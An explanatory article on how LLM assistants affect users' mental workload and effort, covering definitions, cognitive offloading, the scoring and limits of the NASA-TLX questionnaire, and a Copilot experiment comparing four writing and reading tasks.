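# How Large Language Model Assistants Change Mental Workload and Cognitive Effort

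## Mental workload, effort and cognitive offloading

Mental workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental capacity, as that person experiences it. According to *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on measuring workload from brain signals, the idea dates from the 1940s and was first meant to improve systems in which people operate machines. Researchers studied pilots early on, then drivers and control-room staff, and more recently people who work with large language model (LLM) assistants, which are chatbots or built-in writing tools that generate text from a user's request. Users of these assistants often report that a task took less effort. "Effort" can mean several things that rise and fall separately, so whether they are right depends on which one they mean.

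### Demands, effort, workload and results

A student might work alone on Monday to read a passage and answer ten multiple-choice questions about it. On Tuesday, the student might do the same task with a similar passage and an LLM assistant open beside it.

The demands of the task come from outside the student. They include the length of the passage, its vocabulary, the subtlety of the questions and the time limit. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* (2026) explains that in ISO 10075-1, the international standard on mental workload, "mental stress" is a neutral term for all such outside influences, and "mental strain" is their immediate effect on the individual. In *Human Mental Workload*, Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish complexity, which belongs to the task, from difficulty, which a person perceives. Tuesday's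 passage is no simpler than Monday's, but the student's job has changed somewhat because writing a request to the assistant and judging the reply are also demands.

Cognitive effort is the mental work the student puts in. It can be less than the task demands, as when a bored student skims and guesses, or more, as when an anxious one rereads every paragraph after finding the answer. According to motivational intensity theory, one of the theories that Longo and colleagues collected, the more people care about success, the harder a task can get before they give up. On Tuesday, unlike Monday, the student can put in almost no effort and still hand in a full answer sheet.

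The workload students feel can differ even when the task is the same, so one may find a passage light and another exhausting. Surroundings can also affect workload. Longo and colleagues give the example of pupils in a noisy classroom, who probably have a higher workload than pupils taught the same lesson in a quiet one. Researchers usually measure felt workload by asking people about it, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of workload after a task.

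The last of the four is the quality of the result, measured here by the number of correct answers. It is a poor guide to the other three. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a review of workload measurement by Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), points out that people under a heavy load often put in more effort or lower their goals. Their scores can therefore stay steady while the strain grows. Doing badly can also make a task feel heavier. An LLM assistant makes the result an even poorer guide. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, by Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant that used reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Copilot answered them easily, so Tuesday's student could use it to get ten out of ten without reading the passage.

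A good result is also different from learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) defines performance as what people do during a task, often with outside support, and learning as a lasting change that lets them use a skill on their own.

### Why capacity is limited

Workload matters because people have limited attention. Kahneman (1973), in *Attention and Effort*, treated attention as effort drawn from a single limited pool. A schoolboy who reads a detective story during a lesson is using his attention for the wrong thing, while a drowsy schoolboy has less attention to use. The effort a person invests corresponds to "what he is doing, rather than what is happening to him". Effort given to one activity is unavailable for another, which is why a driver about to turn into traffic normally breaks off a conversation. When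 the combined demands exceed the pool, performance fails. An assistant that finds the relevant line in the passage therefore leaves the student more attention for weighing the answers, though the student may use it to daydream instead. Bruya and Tang (2018), in *Is attention really effort?*, retraced Kahneman's argument and concluded that he never clearly defined effort, which makes it hard to say how much effort a tool saves.

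Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), replaced the single pool with several. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and steering both need the eyes. Wickens sorts resources along four dimensions: the stage of processing (perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action), the code (spatial or verbal), the sense (sight or hearing) and, within sight, the kind of vision (focal vision for reading and recognising things, ambient vision for orientation and movement). A simple formula then predicts how badly two simultaneous tasks will interfere:

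interference (0 to 8) = demand of both tasks (0 to 4) + shared resources (0 to 4)

Each task scores 0 for demand if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair scores another point for each dimension on which both tasks need the same resource. Suppose the student tries to read a difficult passage and the assistant's easy written summary at once. The tasks score 3 for demand and 4 for conflict on all four dimensions, for a total of 7. If the summary is spoken instead, the tasks share only the stage and the code, and the total drops to 5.

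According to Wickens, the separate pools matter mainly when several tasks together overload a person. Below that point, people have spare capacity, and workload depends on the total demand, regardless of which pool it falls on. Much desk work with an LLM assistant probably falls below that point. The student may therefore find Tuesday far lighter than Monday but get the same score on both days, because they had enough capacity each time.

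### One definition out of 68

Longo and colleagues counted 68 definitions of mental workload in the literature. None is universally accepted, and Xie and Salvendy remarked that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is". Babaei and colleagues sort such definitions by what they focus on. Some equate workload with the demands on the person, and others with the effort the person devotes to the task, relative to their capacity for effort. A smaller group is based on performance, for example by comparing the time a task requires with the time available. The most cited definitions combine all of these, which makes them hard to apply.

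Mental workload here means the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity, as that person experiences it. This definition follows Wickens but adds the person's experience because researchers mostly measure workload by asking people. Cognitive effort remains a separate term for the work actually done.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether workload is a real quantity that can only be measured indirectly. If it is, then ratings, bodily signals and performance should broadly move together, since they would all reflect the same thing. Most recent research assumes that workload is real in this sense, but Babaei and colleagues cite several studies in which the measures diverge. They suggest that workload may be only a convenient summary of what a particular scale records, or that each existing definition captures a different part of it. Until other measures agree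 with the ratings, a reported fall in workload is safest read as a fall in the ratings people gave.

Cognitive load, a related term from the psychology of learning, covers three kinds of load. Longo and colleagues describe intrinsic load as the effort the task itself requires, extraneous load as the effort added by how the task is presented, and germane load as the effort a learner puts into building lasting knowledge. For the student, the passage's tangled argument imposes intrinsic load. Flipping between the text and a separate page of questions adds extraneous load. Working out how the argument fits together and remembering the pattern for next time is germane load.

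*Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate*, a paper on estimating load from brain recordings, treats cognitive load and mental workload as interchangeable because nobody has formally shown a difference. Babaei and colleagues object that the terms have substantially different meanings and come from different disciplines. The distinction matters in practice for learning. A teacher would want to remove extraneous load and keep germane load, but a student may report the same relief after losing either one. Lower load can free working memory, as Yan and colleagues note, but learners do not necessarily use it to think harder about the material. Even within cognitive load theory, it remains unclear whether the three types of load are independent or can be added together.

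### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading is a long-standing habit, usually defined as physical action that changes what information a person must process to do a task, and so reduces the mental demand (Risko and Gilbert, 2016, *Cognitive Offloading*). For example, people tilt their heads to look at a rotated picture instead of rotating it mentally, set reminders on their phones, write shopping lists and follow satellite navigation.

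In most of these cases the tool stores something or carries out one step, and the person does the rest. On Monday the student might underline key sentences or look up a word but would still have to answer the questions, whereas an LLM assistant can answer them.

According to *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), earlier digital tools mainly supported narrow, low-level steps, whereas generative AI also supports synthesis, comprehension and reasoning, and can automate whole sequences such as planning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says that older tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their thoughts, and that generative AI can take over composition too. The paper leaves open whether generative AI will have different consequences from earlier tools.

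*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) borrows a stronger term, "cognitive surrender", from Shaw and Nave. It means adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny and giving up control of the problem-solving. Using a calculator for arithmetic is ordinary offloading, because the person still decides what to calculate. The distinction depends on how people use a tool, so one student can offload while another surrenders with the same assistant on the same passage.

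*Doom Researching* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of cognitive offloading. Assistive offloading helps with memory or processing but leaves the judgement to the person, as when a researcher has an AI fetch a reference. Substitutive offloading, the intermediate category, replaces a whole operation, as when a researcher has the AI summarise a section of the literature instead of reading it. In disruptive offloading, the AI decides which questions matter and what to conclude. These categories are conceptual, and real use will often fall into more than one.

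Offloading is not harmful in itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) uses the term "answer offloading" for the damaging kind, in which learners hand over the work that the task is meant to teach them to do. By that standard, whether offloading is harmful depends on the purpose of the task. A manager who needs the gist of a passage before a meeting can get it from an assistant without harm, but a student who does the same in a reading lesson misses the practice the lesson was meant to provide.

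### Three readings of "less effort"

Suppose the student says that Tuesday took less effort. The same thinking may have become easier because the student asked the assistant what two old-fashioned words meant before reading the passage and choosing the answers. In learning theory terms, this would have removed some load that had little to do with the questions.

Or the student may have pasted the passage and questions into the assistant and copied out the replies. Effort is then lower because the student did little of the reading or reasoning.

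It is also possible that the student's thinking shifted from searching for answers to testing the assistant's answers against the passage. Other work can arise before the assistant produces anything. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) identifies specifying goals and breaking a task into parts for the AI as the counterpart of offloading. A long report needs much more of this work than a multiple-choice test does.

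A single workload rating cannot separate these cases, and neither can a count of how often someone used the assistant. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) proposes looking at who carries out each operation, such as retrieving, generating, comparing or revising. Two people may each use an AI ten times, but if one has it polish sentences and the other has it produce the core of an argument, they are left with very different amounts of thinking to do. Self-reports may miss this difference because workers may not notice that they are offloading, as *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* warns. Better evidence would be a record of the requests, the time the student spent on the passage, and a later test without the assistant. A workload rating also combines the work a student drops with the work they take on, as when a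 student skips the reading and then spends five minutes checking, which is a smaller task.

### Structured and subjective tasks

How much an assistant can take over depends on the task. A structured task has set requirements or checkable answers, like the reading test or an event plan with listed parts. In a subjective task, such as writing a poem or an account of a favourite film, the content or the standard of success depends on the person doing it. The assistant can find everything it needs for the reading test on the page, but it has no access to the student's memory of first seeing the film.

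Russell and colleagues built their experiment on this contrast, with four tasks along what they call a gradient of subjectivity. They had noticed that the more structure and detail a task has, the more structured and detailed Copilot's output becomes. They therefore expected Copilot to help most at the structured end and to struggle with personal reflection, which relies on episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own life. But a single gradient folds together three properties:

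| Task | Structure | Creativity | Dependence on personal memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | High: correct answers exist | Low | Low |
| Event planning | High: detailed checklists | Some | Some |
| Short poem on a broad theme | Low | High | Some |
| Reflection on a favourite album or film | Low | Little required | High |

A task's structure, its need for creativity and its reliance on personal memory can vary independently. A medical history form is highly structured and requires no creativity, but the patient has to complete it from memory. A limerick about an imaginary king is creative and has strict rules, but requires no memories. An assistant can write a passable poem about joy without knowing anything about the student, but to write the reflection it would need the student to explain why they love a particular album. Both tasks count as subjective, so if people find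 an assistant more helpful with one than the other, subjectivity does not explain the difference.

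## How the NASA-TLX turns effort into a score

The student from the reading test could use the NASA-TLX to measure how much lighter the work felt on Tuesday, with the assistant, than on Monday. Hart and Staveland introduced the questionnaire in 1988 in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, and its first users worked in aviation. It has since become the standard tool in research on how people use computers. According to *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026), 522 papers at CHI, a leading conference in that field, used it between 2006 and 2024, including nearly 10% of CHI's 2024 papers.

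Hart and Staveland defined workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. An assistant complicates that definition because it produces part of the performance.

### Six ratings

Researchers call the six ratings subscales.

| Subscale | What the person rates | Ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering, searching and deciding the task required | Low to high |
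| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | Low to high |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | Low to high |
| Performance | How successful they think they were, and how satisfied they are with that | Good to poor |
| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically, to perform as they did | Low to high |
| Frustration | How discouraged, irritated or stressed they felt, as opposed to content and relaxed | Low to high |

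Each scale is a line with 21 marks, running from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Hart and Staveland noted that people tend to answer in round numbers and cannot feel very small differences, so finer steps would add little.

On the Performance subscale, 0 means perfect and 100 means failure, the reverse of what most people expect. Hart and Staveland chose this direction because better performance usually goes with lower workload, so a high rating on any subscale raises the total. They also warned that people giving their ratings aloud might assume a high number meant they had done well.

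Hart and Staveland based the six subscales on 16 experiments, with tasks ranging from mental arithmetic to simulated flight. They left out fatigue, which people seemed to regard as separate from workload, and stress, which overlapped with almost everything else. They also merged mental and physical effort into one item to keep the form short, and called that decision arbitrary.

Ratings of mental demand and effort move together in practice. Their correlation was .76 in Hart and Staveland's validation study, so a fall in both is not two independent pieces of evidence. An assistant also makes the word "required" in the mental demand question ambiguous. A student who copied out the assistant's answers could rate mental demand high because the passage was hard, or low because copying is easy.

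### From six ratings to one score

In the original procedure, the person also says which subscales mattered most. Six subscales make 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. The number of times they pick a subscale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the six weights always add up to 15. The overall score is then:

weighted NASA-TLX = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

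Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the Raw TLX:

Raw TLX = sum of the six ratings ÷ 6

The numbers below are invented. They show how one student might rate the reading test on each day, with one possible set of weights.

| Subscale | Without AI | With AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 35 | 5 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 50 | 30 | 3 |
| Performance (0 is perfect) | 30 | 20 | 2 |
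| Effort | 65 | 30 | 4 |
| Frustration | 40 | 45 | 1 |
| **Raw TLX** | **43.3** | **27.5** | |
| **Weighted NASA-TLX** | **57.3** | **31.3** | |

The Raw TLX falls by 15.8 points even though the student was more frustrated when using the assistant, which the total alone doesn't show. This combination is somewhat unusual. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies and found that mental effort generally feels unpleasant, so effort and frustration should normally fall together. When effort falls but frustration rises, something about the assistant itself may be annoying the user.

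The weighted score falls by 26.0 points, much more than the raw score, because this student gave most of the weight to the two subscales that improved most. Another student could give identical ratings but weight frustration most heavily (5), followed by performance (4), time pressure (3), mental demand (2) and effort (1). That student's weighted score would fall by only 12 points, from 45 to 33.

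Researchers have long disagreed about whether the weights are worth collecting. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favours the full procedure because the raw and weighted averages can differ greatly in particular cases, as they do here. But the weights are crude. Babaei and colleagues point out that someone who ranks the subscales consistently must give the top one exactly a third of the total weight and the bottom one none, whatever they felt. They also cite an analysis by Nygren, who found that the smaller differences between people reported by Hart and Staveland came from simple averaging rather than from the weights. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* looked at 29 studies that compared the two methods. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick".

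The timing of the comparisons also matters. Hart and Staveland wanted people to make them after each kind of task, because weights chosen in the abstract had been little better than a single overall rating at detecting changes in difficulty. In Hart's later account, people choose the weights once, at the start of a study, based on their personal idea of workload. Those weights can't reflect a later shift in burden from reading to checking, which an assistant may cause. Choosing new weights each day could capture that shift, but changes in the score would then combine changes in ratings and weights. The Raw TLX at least avoids this problem because it doesn't use weights.

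It does not prevent mistakes in scoring the performance item. Suppose the questionnaire asks "How successful were you?" on a scale where 100 is complete success, and the student answers 70 on Monday and 80 on Tuesday. A researcher has to subtract each answer from 100 before averaging. If the researcher forgets, the totals become 50 and 37.5, and the drop shrinks from 15.8 points to 12.5. If the student had done worse with the assistant, the same mistake would have made the drop look too large. Readers can rarely catch this unless the paper prints the item and its scoring. Taylor studied how such reversals, rounding and the design of the scales affect measured workload in *Tipping the Scales*.

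### What the total hides when an assistant does part of the work

The Raw TLX weights all six subscales equally, so a better result lowers the total even when effort is unchanged. If the student hands in the assistant's perfect answers and moves the performance rating from 30 to 0, that alone lowers the total by 5 points. Yet people seem to give their results little independent weight when they judge how heavy a task was. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, six men did 13 laboratory tasks and rated the overall workload of each. When the researchers predicted that rating from the six subscales, performance had a coefficient of .05 across all tasks, compared with .38 for mental demand and .24 for effort.

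When someone uses an assistant, it is unclear whose performance the item refers to. One student might report complete success because every answer was right, while another might report failure because they had done none of the reading.

Physical demand causes the opposite problem. It made sense for tasks with a control stick, but for someone typing at a desk it stays near zero with or without AI, so including it in the average dilutes any change in the other five. Without physical demand, the invented student's average would fall from 51 to 32, a drop of 19 points instead of 15.8. Including it makes both the workload and the reduction look smaller than a mental measure would, though it does not bias the comparison towards either day.

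A single rating after the task also has to stand for everything that happened during it. Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates the peak workload, the average and the accumulated total, which is the area under the curve of workload over time. Ratings reflect all three in unknown proportions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the student works for 30 minutes on Monday at a steady load of 50. On Tuesday they spend ten minutes at 30, prompting and reading replies, and then five minutes at 80, trying to work out whether a suspicious answer is wrong:

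| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 50 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 46.7 |
| Accumulated (load × minutes) | 1,500 | 700 |

Tuesday had a higher peak workload than the other day, about the same average and less than half the total. A student who says it "took less effort" may be thinking of the total, while one who says it was exhausting may be remembering the peak. Memory affects the ratings because people fill in the form afterwards and, as Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, can forget details of what they did. A researcher who wants to measure the peak can ask for quick ratings during the task, but this interrupts it.

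Researchers also use different versions of the NASA-TLX. Babaei and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 CHI papers that had measured workload. Fourteen described altered scales: seven used 7 points, four used 10, two used 20 and one used 11. Twenty never calculated an overall score, and two used the mental demand item alone. Only 16 stated whether they had weighted the ratings. NASA added to the confusion by publishing inconsistent versions of the form.

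Studies of LLM assistants that use 5-, 7-, 10- and 100-point scales are therefore not directly comparable. Arithmetic can put them on the same range:

score from 0 to 100 = 100 × (rating − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

When scales that start at 1 are converted to a 0–100 range, a rating of 2 becomes 25 on a 5-point scale, 17 on a 7-point scale and 11 on a 10-point scale. But the conversion doesn't correct for differences in how people use these scales. The smallest possible change on a 5-point scale is 25 points, so a student who felt slightly relieved must report either no relief or a lot. Hart and Staveland also warned that scales with fewer than six or seven steps are especially prone to distortion near the ends.

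When Hart and Staveland had people rate the same tasks on paper and on a computer, the computer ratings were 7 points higher on average, although the pattern across tasks was almost identical. That difference is nearly half the saving in the invented example. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that differences in how the scales look and how researchers round the answers may also bias results. These effects need not distort a comparison within one study if everyone fills in the same form under both conditions.

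### Does the score follow the workload?

Babaei and colleagues tested whether the Raw TLX would register a known change in difficulty. They recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 98 of them. Participants typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and participants pressed the bar when the right group was lit. Each group of letters stayed lit for one second for half of the participants and for half a second for the rest. Everyone typed twice, once after an easy memory task and once after a hard one, and rated only the typing.

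The faster keyboard was harder to use in that it required an average of 11.81 scanning steps per character, compared with 5.64 on the slower one. But the mean Raw TLX score was slightly lower in the hard group (48) than in the easy group (52), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .19). A second workload questionnaire, which asks about 17 separate mental and physical resources, did not distinguish the groups either. Scores on the two questionnaires were only weakly correlated (.23), although both are meant to measure workload.

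The result is a warning, but a weaker one than it looks. People missed more chances on the fast keyboard, but each step lasted half as long, so on these averages a character took about 5.9 seconds on the fast keyboard and 5.6 on the slow one. People who missed more chances but got another one sooner may not have felt a much higher workload. Each participant also used only one speed, so they had nothing to compare it with. Babaei and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the scales less sensitive, and that one experiment on one typing method cannot invalidate a questionnaire.

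The comparison matters because people have no fixed internal scale for workload. Hart and Staveland found that people disagreed widely about the absolute number for a task but ranked tasks quite consistently. That favours a within-subjects design, in which each participant works both with and without the assistant. A study that gives the assistant to only one group has the same weakness as the typing experiment, and a null result from it is weak evidence that the assistant leaves workload unchanged.

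In a within-subjects design, a task can seem heavier or lighter because of what came just before it, which Hart calls a context effect. For example, unaided writing may feel harder right after writing with an assistant. Babaei and colleagues saw no carry-over of this kind. Ratings of the typing averaged 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one, but the scale had not reflected the change in typing speed, so it might not reflect a carry-over either. Studies of LLM assistants can address this problem by varying the order of the conditions.

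Hart surveyed 550 studies from the NASA-TLX's first two decades and judged the questionnaire "reliably sensitive to experimentally important manipulations". In one of the original laboratory tasks, for example, average ratings rose from 47 on the easiest version to 73 on the hardest, while performance scores fell. In another of Hart and Staveland's studies, people rated the same tasks twice, four weeks apart, and their ratings were similar, with a correlation of .83. More recently, Darejeh and colleagues reviewed 87 usability experiments and found that NASA-TLX scores tended to agree with behavioural measures such as task duration and completion.

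Hart helped create the scale, and the 550 studies were not a random sample. Hart also conceded that when the scale shows no difference, it is almost impossible to tell whether it missed a real one or there was none. Still, a questionnaire that measured nothing would not have produced such consistent results for so long.

The evidence for the NASA-TLX is weaker when it is used to study assistants. In the older experiments, researchers typically made a task harder or easier while the person kept doing it, whereas an assistant changes how much of the task the person does. Agreement between scores and task duration is also poor evidence that the scores measure effort, because software that writes quickly shortens the task no matter how hard the user thinks.

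### What a difference of 15.8 points means

The NASA-TLX cannot show that the invented student's workload fell by 37%, even though the score fell by that much, from 43.3 to 27.5. Hart and Staveland acknowledged that their numbers "may not have provided even interval data", meaning that a ten-point step might not represent the same amount of workload everywhere on the scale. Babaei and colleagues report that Estes later found evidence that ratings follow workload along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The same reduction in workload would therefore lower a rating more if it started near 50 than if it started near 15, so an assistant could save as much work on an easy task as on a moderate one and appear to save less.

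Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, raise a more basic objection to combining the subscales at all. They tested each subscale and found that, for groups of people, it can usually be treated as an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal differences. For a single person the subscales are only ordinal, so a rating of 70 means more than a rating of 35, but not necessarily twice as much or 35 units more. They found both the weighted and raw combined scores mathematically meaningless, and advise researchers to analyse the six subscales separately.

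In the Raw TLX, a 5-point rise in frustration cancels a 5-point fall in mental demand, though nobody has shown that the two are equivalent. For the invented student, every consistent ranking of the six subscales gives a lower score for Tuesday, but the drop ranges from 5.3 to 26.3 points depending on the ranking. The score falls under every ranking because five of the six ratings fell or stayed the same. If frustration had risen more, whether the score fell would have depended on the weights.

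Hart is less concerned about combining the subscales. Researchers often complain that they are correlated, and Hart replies that this shows they all measure some aspect of the same thing. Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, also found the subscales associated with one another across 384 papers. But correlation does not answer Bolton and colleagues, because two ratings can rise and fall together and still be in different units, as height and weight do. The two sides differ little in practice, since Hart also considers the separate subscales one of the questionnaire's strengths, useful for finding the source of a problem. For an LLM assistant, a table of all six ratings is more useful than the total, although making six comparisons increases the risk of a false positive.

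Babaei and colleagues cite two efforts to make the total score easier to interpret by collecting typical values. Hertzum reviewed 556 papers and found an average of 42, with scores spread evenly on either side. Grier gathered 1,173 scores from 237 papers, ranging from 6.21 to 88.5. Even two of Grier's samples in which people only had to wait averaged 12.0 and 14.8.

By these standards, the invented student's workload was ordinary on Monday, and on Tuesday it was roughly 13 to 15 points above the score for sitting and waiting. The lowest scores in practice are evidently above zero, so an assistant has less room to lower the score than the 0-to-100 range suggests.

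Typical values depend heavily on who is answering and what they do. In a review of 87 studies of healthcare work, Hertzum found a mean of 49 in real-life settings, but 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians. If a hospital gave physicians an assistant and then compared their scores with the general average of 42, it would learn nothing about the assistant. There is also no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high. Hart thought in 2006 that the field was a long way from having one.

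### Single questions and reworded items

Some studies use only one question. The best-known example in research on learning is Paas's nine-point scale, on which people rate the mental effort they invested from "very, very low" to "very, very high". On other single-item scales, which have 5 or 7 points, people rate how difficult the task was. Darejeh and colleagues report that effort and difficulty ratings usually correlate, so researchers have often treated them as nearly interchangeable. But the two ratings can differ when people use an assistant. For example, the student who copied the answers might truthfully rate the passage as very difficult and their own effort as very low.

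A single effort question avoids several problems with the NASA-TLX. A better result does not lower the score, a physical demand rating does not dilute it, and there are no separate ratings to combine. The question is also short enough to repeat after each stage of a task. *Investigating the Task Load* cites a suggestion by Hendy and colleagues that one rating gives a good estimate of workload.

Hart and Staveland moved away from single overall ratings because people meant such different things by workload. One person might rate time pressure while another rated effort, and the spread of ratings for the same task was often as large as half the average. Asking specifically about mental effort reduces this problem but does not remove it. People using an assistant still have to decide whether to count the effort of writing requests and checking replies, and a low rating does not show whether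 they did.

Li, Li and Lu (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence and terminology work*, reworded the NASA-TLX to ask about LLM use. They surveyed 1,760 people who had recently used LLMs for terminology work (finding, defining and translating specialist terms). Their mental demand item asked how much mental activity it took "to formulate prompts, comprehend AI outputs, and make professional judgements". People answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers reversed the performance item by subtracting each answer from 8.

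The reworded scale was reasonably reliable. Its internal consistency, a measure of how similarly people answer the items, was .845, above the usual minimum of .70. It fell slightly short on a stricter test, in which what the six items had in common explained 47.6% of their variation on average, compared with the conventional minimum of 50%. Physical demand and performance clearly fit this kind of work least well, and when Li and colleagues repeated their main analysis without those two items, the results stayed consistent. This supports their findings but makes it less clear what the two items contribute.

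Researchers disagree about whether such changes are wise. Darejeh and colleagues say researchers should adapt the standard questions to the software under study, while Babaei and colleagues recommend using only validated versions. Hart thought changing the instrument to improve its fit could be an excellent strategy, but only if researchers first established that the new version was valid, sensitive and reliable.

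Reworded items make it harder to measure how much effort an assistant saves. They suited the terminology survey because everyone in it used an LLM, but a person working without one has no prompts to write or output to judge, and so cannot answer the same questions. If the two conditions use different wording, part of any difference in the scores may come from the wording. It is safer to keep the original items in both conditions and ask people who use the assistant separate questions about prompting and checking. Those answers would stay out of the total, but they would show whether a student who reports less mental demand has also taken on new work.

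## One experiment across four tasks: reading, planning, poetry and personal reflection

Russell and colleagues had the same people work with and without an LLM assistant, and measured their workload each time with the Raw TLX. People reported less workload with the assistant when they answered reading questions, planned an event or wrote a poem. The assistant made no clear difference when they wrote about a favourite film or album. The researchers attributed this exception to people's use of memories from their own lives, partly based on brain recordings, but this explanation is less convincing than the workload results.

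### The tasks and the order

Twenty healthy people aged 18 to 25 took part, each for a $25 gift card. They worked in Microsoft Word with Copilot, which at the time ran on a variant of GPT-4. Word offers Copilot in several places, but the researchers let participants use only the chat window beside the page, which kept the training short and the interface simple. Participants could ask Copilot to write or improve text, answer questions about the document or give general information.

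After five minutes of practice, each person did two versions of each of the four tasks, one with Copilot and one without, in a 4 × 2 within-subjects design.

| Task | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Questions adapted from a 2016 SAT practice test | Questions adapted from another 2016 practice test |
| Event planning | A plan of up to a page for a student leadership retreat, with a name, agenda, quiet location, provision for well-being and a way to select candidates | A plan of the same length for an alumni networking event, with a name, speakers, location and ways to bring alumni and students together |
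| Poem | 10 to 15 lines on the beauty of nature | 10 to 15 lines on a moment of unexpected joy |
| Personal reflection | Two detailed paragraphs on how a favourite film connects with one's own experiences or memories | The same for a favourite album |

The researchers went through several rounds of tasks to avoid any that would take people too long or that Copilot could finish perfectly with one click, though the reading questions still came close to the latter. The film or album had to date from before 2020, presumably so that Copilot would know it.

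The researchers ranked the tasks by how subjective they were. They expected Copilot to leave readers with little to do, to help planners somewhat less, and to produce a poem quickly but have difficulty making it personal.

Each task had two versions, such as planning a retreat and planning a networking event. The researchers varied which version each person did with Copilot, so that a difference between the versions would not be mistaken for an effect of Copilot. This is called counterbalancing. They also randomised the order of the four tasks and balanced it across people. Unaided workload scores did not differ significantly between the two versions of any task, but with only about ten people per version, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

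The paper does not report whether people used Copilot first as often as second, so the kind of context effect Hart described could have distorted the comparison. A task's position in the session may also have mattered. Copilot lowered scores by 2.6 to 3.8 points less on the fourth task than on each of the earlier ones, though none of these differences was significant. Balancing the task order should have spread any such effect across the four tasks.

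### How to read the interaction

Russell and colleagues analysed the ratings with a linear mixed model. In effect, it splits every workload score into three parts:

score = average for that task and condition + that person's usual deviation + leftover variation

The middle term accounts for some people rating everything high and others rating everything low, so the model mainly compares ratings from the same person.

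Averaged over the four tasks, Copilot lowered workload by about 3.8 points (p < .001). This average describes the results poorly because people reported a clear reduction on three tasks and almost none on the other. There was a strong interaction between Copilot use and task (p < .001), meaning that Copilot's effect on workload depended on the task.

An interaction is a difference between differences. Copilot lowered workload by 5.80 points for the poem and 0.17 for the reflection, so the two effects differ by 5.63. Each has a standard error of 0.97, which is roughly how far an estimate like this tends to miss by chance. The standard error of the gap between them is larger:

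√(0.97² + 0.97²) = 1.37

The gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The poem result was significant and the reflection result was not, but that alone would not show that the effects differ, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The table below adds approximate 95% intervals (each estimate plus or minus 1.98 standard errors). Quality is scored from 0 to 1 for the three tasks that people graded, and enjoyment is rated from 0 to 10.

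| Task | Fall in workload | 95% interval | Quality with Copilot | Enjoyment with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 5.80 | 3.9 to 7.7 | No clear change (+0.01) | +1.80 |
| Reading | 5.46 | 3.5 to 7.4 | More correct answers | +2.25 |
| Planning | 3.66 | 1.7 to 5.6 | Higher (about +0.11) | +1.35 |
| Reflection | 0.17 | −1.8 to 2.1 | No clear change (+0.02) | No clear change (−0.55) |

The interval for the reflection task runs from a small increase in workload to a small decrease. The range of the scale is missing from the paper's text, so it is unclear how small these changes are.

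A standard error of 0.97 with 20 people implies that individual scores typically fell about 3 points from the model's predictions. On the usual 0-to-100 form, which is marked in steps of 5, that would be a difference of less than four steps in total across six ratings. People are rarely that consistent, and the same participants' enjoyment ratings varied by about 2 points on a 10-point range. The researchers therefore more likely numbered the form's 21 marks from 0 to 20 or from 1 to 21.

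If so, every figure must be multiplied by five to compare it with a score out of 100. The savings become about 29 points for the poem, 27 for reading and 18 for planning, all of them large. The reflection estimate becomes about 1 point, with an interval from roughly −9 to 10, so the experiment cannot rule out a saving of 10 points, which would be worth having. If the scale did run to 100, the reflection estimate is close to zero with a narrow interval, and the savings on the other tasks are modest.

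An average effect near zero for the reflection task might mean that Copilot changed workload little for anyone, or that it reduced workload for some people and increased it for others. The statistical model accounts for differences in participants' usual workload, but not in how much Copilot helps them.

### Three helped tasks and one exception

The researchers had predicted the largest saving for reading, then planning, then the poem, then the reflection. The poem had the largest saving, but the savings for the poem, reading and planning do not differ significantly. Poem and reading are 0.34 points apart (p = .804), reading and planning 1.80 (p = .192), and poem and planning 2.14 (p = .121). All three differ significantly from the saving for the reflection.

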